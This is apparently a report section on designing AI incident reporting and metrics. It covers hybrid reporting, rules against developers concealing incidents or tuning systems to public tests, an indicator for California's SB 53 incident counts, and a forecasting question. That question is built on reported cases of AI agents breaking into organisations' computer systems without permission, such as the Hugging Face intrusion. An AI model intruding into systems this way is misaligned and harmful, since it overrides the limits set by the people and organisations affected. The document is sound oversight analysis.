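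Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from the public. All three would share a minimum set of standard fields so that the records can be added up. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also favour a hybrid. They would at first require reports of only a few severe kinds of event, so that agencies aren't overwhelmed, and widen the requirement later.

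Starting with a narrow scope makes sense only if some events fall within it. Gailmard and colleagues count security breaches as severe events, so the one at Hugging Face would presumably have qualified, but California decided it fell outside SB 53. For AI, a sensible hybrid would publish figures, with names attached, that outsiders can check, such as retest results and repair times counted from the date of an outside report. Near misses and reports from staff would go to a confidential channel, which would publish the patterns it finds.

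### Eight design rules

**Every count should be published with a measure of detection.** Otherwise a developer can lower its count by searching less thoroughly for events. An auditor can plant test events, and the publisher can report the share that monitoring caught alongside the count. Planting events costs money, and the share will overstate how many real events are caught if the planted ones are easier to spot.

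**A published rate should include its numerator and denominator.** The rate alone hides lost reports and changes in the type of work. Gailmard and colleagues point out that reports can't show how large a risk is unless people know how much the system is used. Usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a range such as "10 to 20 million agent tasks" would be enough for most purposes.

**Incidents that developers report themselves should be treated more favorably than those outsiders discover**, to discourage concealment. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million in lost business, and outsiders would find one in ten of the incidents it hid. On average, the developer saves money by hiding incidents unless being found out costs more than $20 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small to change that by itself. Under this rule, some developers will get credit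 they don't deserve, for instance by confessing after a journalist calls. Credit should go only to reports made before an outsider got in touch, and deliberate misconduct should never qualify.

**Publishers should fix definitions in advance and log every change.** When some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, companies didn't report thefts in which the key was stolen too, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole. Definitions should also cover awkward cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies 1,901 AI incidents, lets coders mark misuse as "unclear" only if the material doesn't show how someone used the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template for recording the model's version and level of autonomy, so later readers can reclassify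 an old incident. Fixed definitions go out of date, and when one has to change, the publisher should report a year of results under both versions.

**Measuring at random dates** makes it harder for a developer to tidy up for a known deadline. If a developer follows its own rules in only half the weeks of the year and an auditor examines four weeks at random, the chance that it followed them in all four is about 1 in 18. Random dates work for things that are always there to inspect, such as the backlog of open faults, but not for rare incidents, because most would fall between visits. Another drawback is that staff have to be ready for an inspection at any time.

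**A grader should keep some test items undisclosed**, because a developer can't prepare for a question it hasn't seen. If a system scores 95% on the public tests and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, its developer has probably tuned it to the public tests. Outsiders can't check the hidden items while they are in use, but the grader can partly make up for this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the items beforehand, as Anthropic does for the flaws its models find, and the items themselves afterwards.

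**Learning from incidents should be separate from punishment.** Staff who expect a report to end in discipline will keep quiet. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. But people who receive protected reports may learn of dangers they can't make anyone fix, as happened with the air traffic controllers' programme. Protection should cover the report but not the facts in it, so that a regulator can still act on evidence from elsewhere.

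**Publishers should retire measures that no longer distinguish developers.** Once every developer scores about 98% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but engineers may still be spending time on them. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews and rules that expire unless someone renews them. Retiring a measure ends a series that people were following. Developers may also lobby over the decision, so the publisher should announce its criteria for dropping a measure in advance.

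### Is it fair to keep changing the test?

A developer with an honest record has reason to dislike some of these rules. It can't challenge a low mark on a question it isn't allowed to see. An inspection may come in its worst week of the year. If the test items change, it can't show customers that it has improved, and a small company will find it harder than a large one to keep up with the changes.

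Results are already hard to compare over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. More rotation of test items won't help. Exam boards have the same problem, so they reuse some questions every year. Suppose a scorecard keeps 50 of its 100 items and replaces the rest. A developer scores 40 on the kept items in both years, but its score on the others falls from 40 to 30. The new items are probably harder, so the drop in its total from 80 to 70 is weak evidence that the developer got worse. Reusing items only partly solves the problem, because developers have had longest to prepare for the kept items, and a steady score on those could hide a decline.

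The fair amount of secrecy depends on the consequences of the result. A company that faces a fine should be able to read the rule beforehand, so legal duties and penalties need public definitions. Hidden test items and random test dates are easier to justify for grades and audits, if an independent reviewer hears complaints and the grader releases old items. Even then, the publisher has to choose between a measure whose results people can compare over many years and one that is hard to prepare for.

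### Rewriting an indicator

"Critical safety incidents reported in 2027" could mean the number of incidents that developers report during 2027, the number that happen in 2027, or the number in the report California publishes that year, which will mostly cover 2026. It could also mean the number the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed" since its last report, because the statute, as Counsel Stack publishes it, requires the Office to summarise those incidents. The statute requires "aggregated information" but doesn't explicitly require a total.

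Summaries of the law are a poor source for the definition. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's overview, includes model behaviour that "materially risks" death or serious injury. Most of the statute's categories require actual harm, so someone using the summary would count many more events than the statute covers.

A usable entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Critical safety incidents that California's Office of Emergency Services reviewed between its first and second annual reports |
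| Definition | SB 53's reporting definition as it stood on 1 January 2027, with a note of how the office merges related events |
| Source | The office's second annual report, due in 2028. If it gives no total, enter "not published", never zero |
| Companion measures from California | Number of developers that filed, share of incidents from internal use, and days from incident to report, if the office releases them |
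| Companion measures from outsiders | Incidents on public lists that seem to meet the same definition, the share that the developer found first, and how much people use the systems |
| Expected direction if correction improves | The count may rise at first and fall later. The share that developers find first should rise, and delays should shrink |
| Signs of gaming | Outside lists grow while the official count doesn't, damage estimates cluster just under $1 billion, or incidents from internal use disappear |
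| Breaks in the series | A new definition, or developers switching to a federal reporting rule |

The entry allows for an early rise because new reporting duties tend to produce one. Dixon and Frase note that American road-safety regulators investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After the regulators made reporting mandatory, they recorded 522 crashes in under two years. This increase doesn't show that cars became twelve times as dangerous, since the reporting rules had changed and the first figure counts investigations while the second counts reports.

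The definition may change. On 18 November a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New Californian laws usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Emergency powers or an urgent bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, could change the definition sooner.

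### Turning it into a forecasting question

It would be a bad idea to ask forecasters whether California's second report will list at least one critical safety incident. The count could easily be zero or hinge on a single developer's decision whether to file one borderline report, so forecasters would be predicting what a few lawyers advise.

A better question relies on people outside the developers:

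> How many organisations will publicly confirm, by 30 June 2028, that an AI agent run by or for a frontier developer got into their computer systems without permission during 2027, and that they knew of the intrusion before the developer told them?

The question needs a few rules, written down before anyone makes a forecast:

- "Frontier developer" means one of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index.
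- Tests and internal use count.
- The developer, a court, a government agency or a published independent investigation must have linked the agent to the developer.
- A warning from the developer counts as telling the organisation only if it identifies the affected system and the approximate date.
- If the evidence on any point is unclear at the deadline, the case doesn't count.

A developer can't change the answer by redefining "incident" or by filing fewer reports with the state. Merging ten intrusions into one incident doesn't change it either, because the question counts affected organisations. Preventing intrusions would lower the number, as would noticing them quickly and telling the victims, and both are real improvements in correction. The deadline leaves six months for late discoveries because the German wiki episode took about four months to become public.

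If the question had been about 2026, the answer would have included Hugging Face, which detected its intruder days before OpenAI made the connection. It probably wouldn't have included the wiki, because posting on a site that anyone can edit isn't breaking in.

A developer could still influence the answer by paying a victim to keep quiet, or by refusing to confirm that an agent was its own and hoping that nobody else can prove it. Pooling nine companies limits what any one of them gains by this. The answer also depends on how many organisations notice intruders and are willing to admit it, so a forecaster should expect it to rise if security software gets better at recognising AI agents, even if the agents behave no worse.
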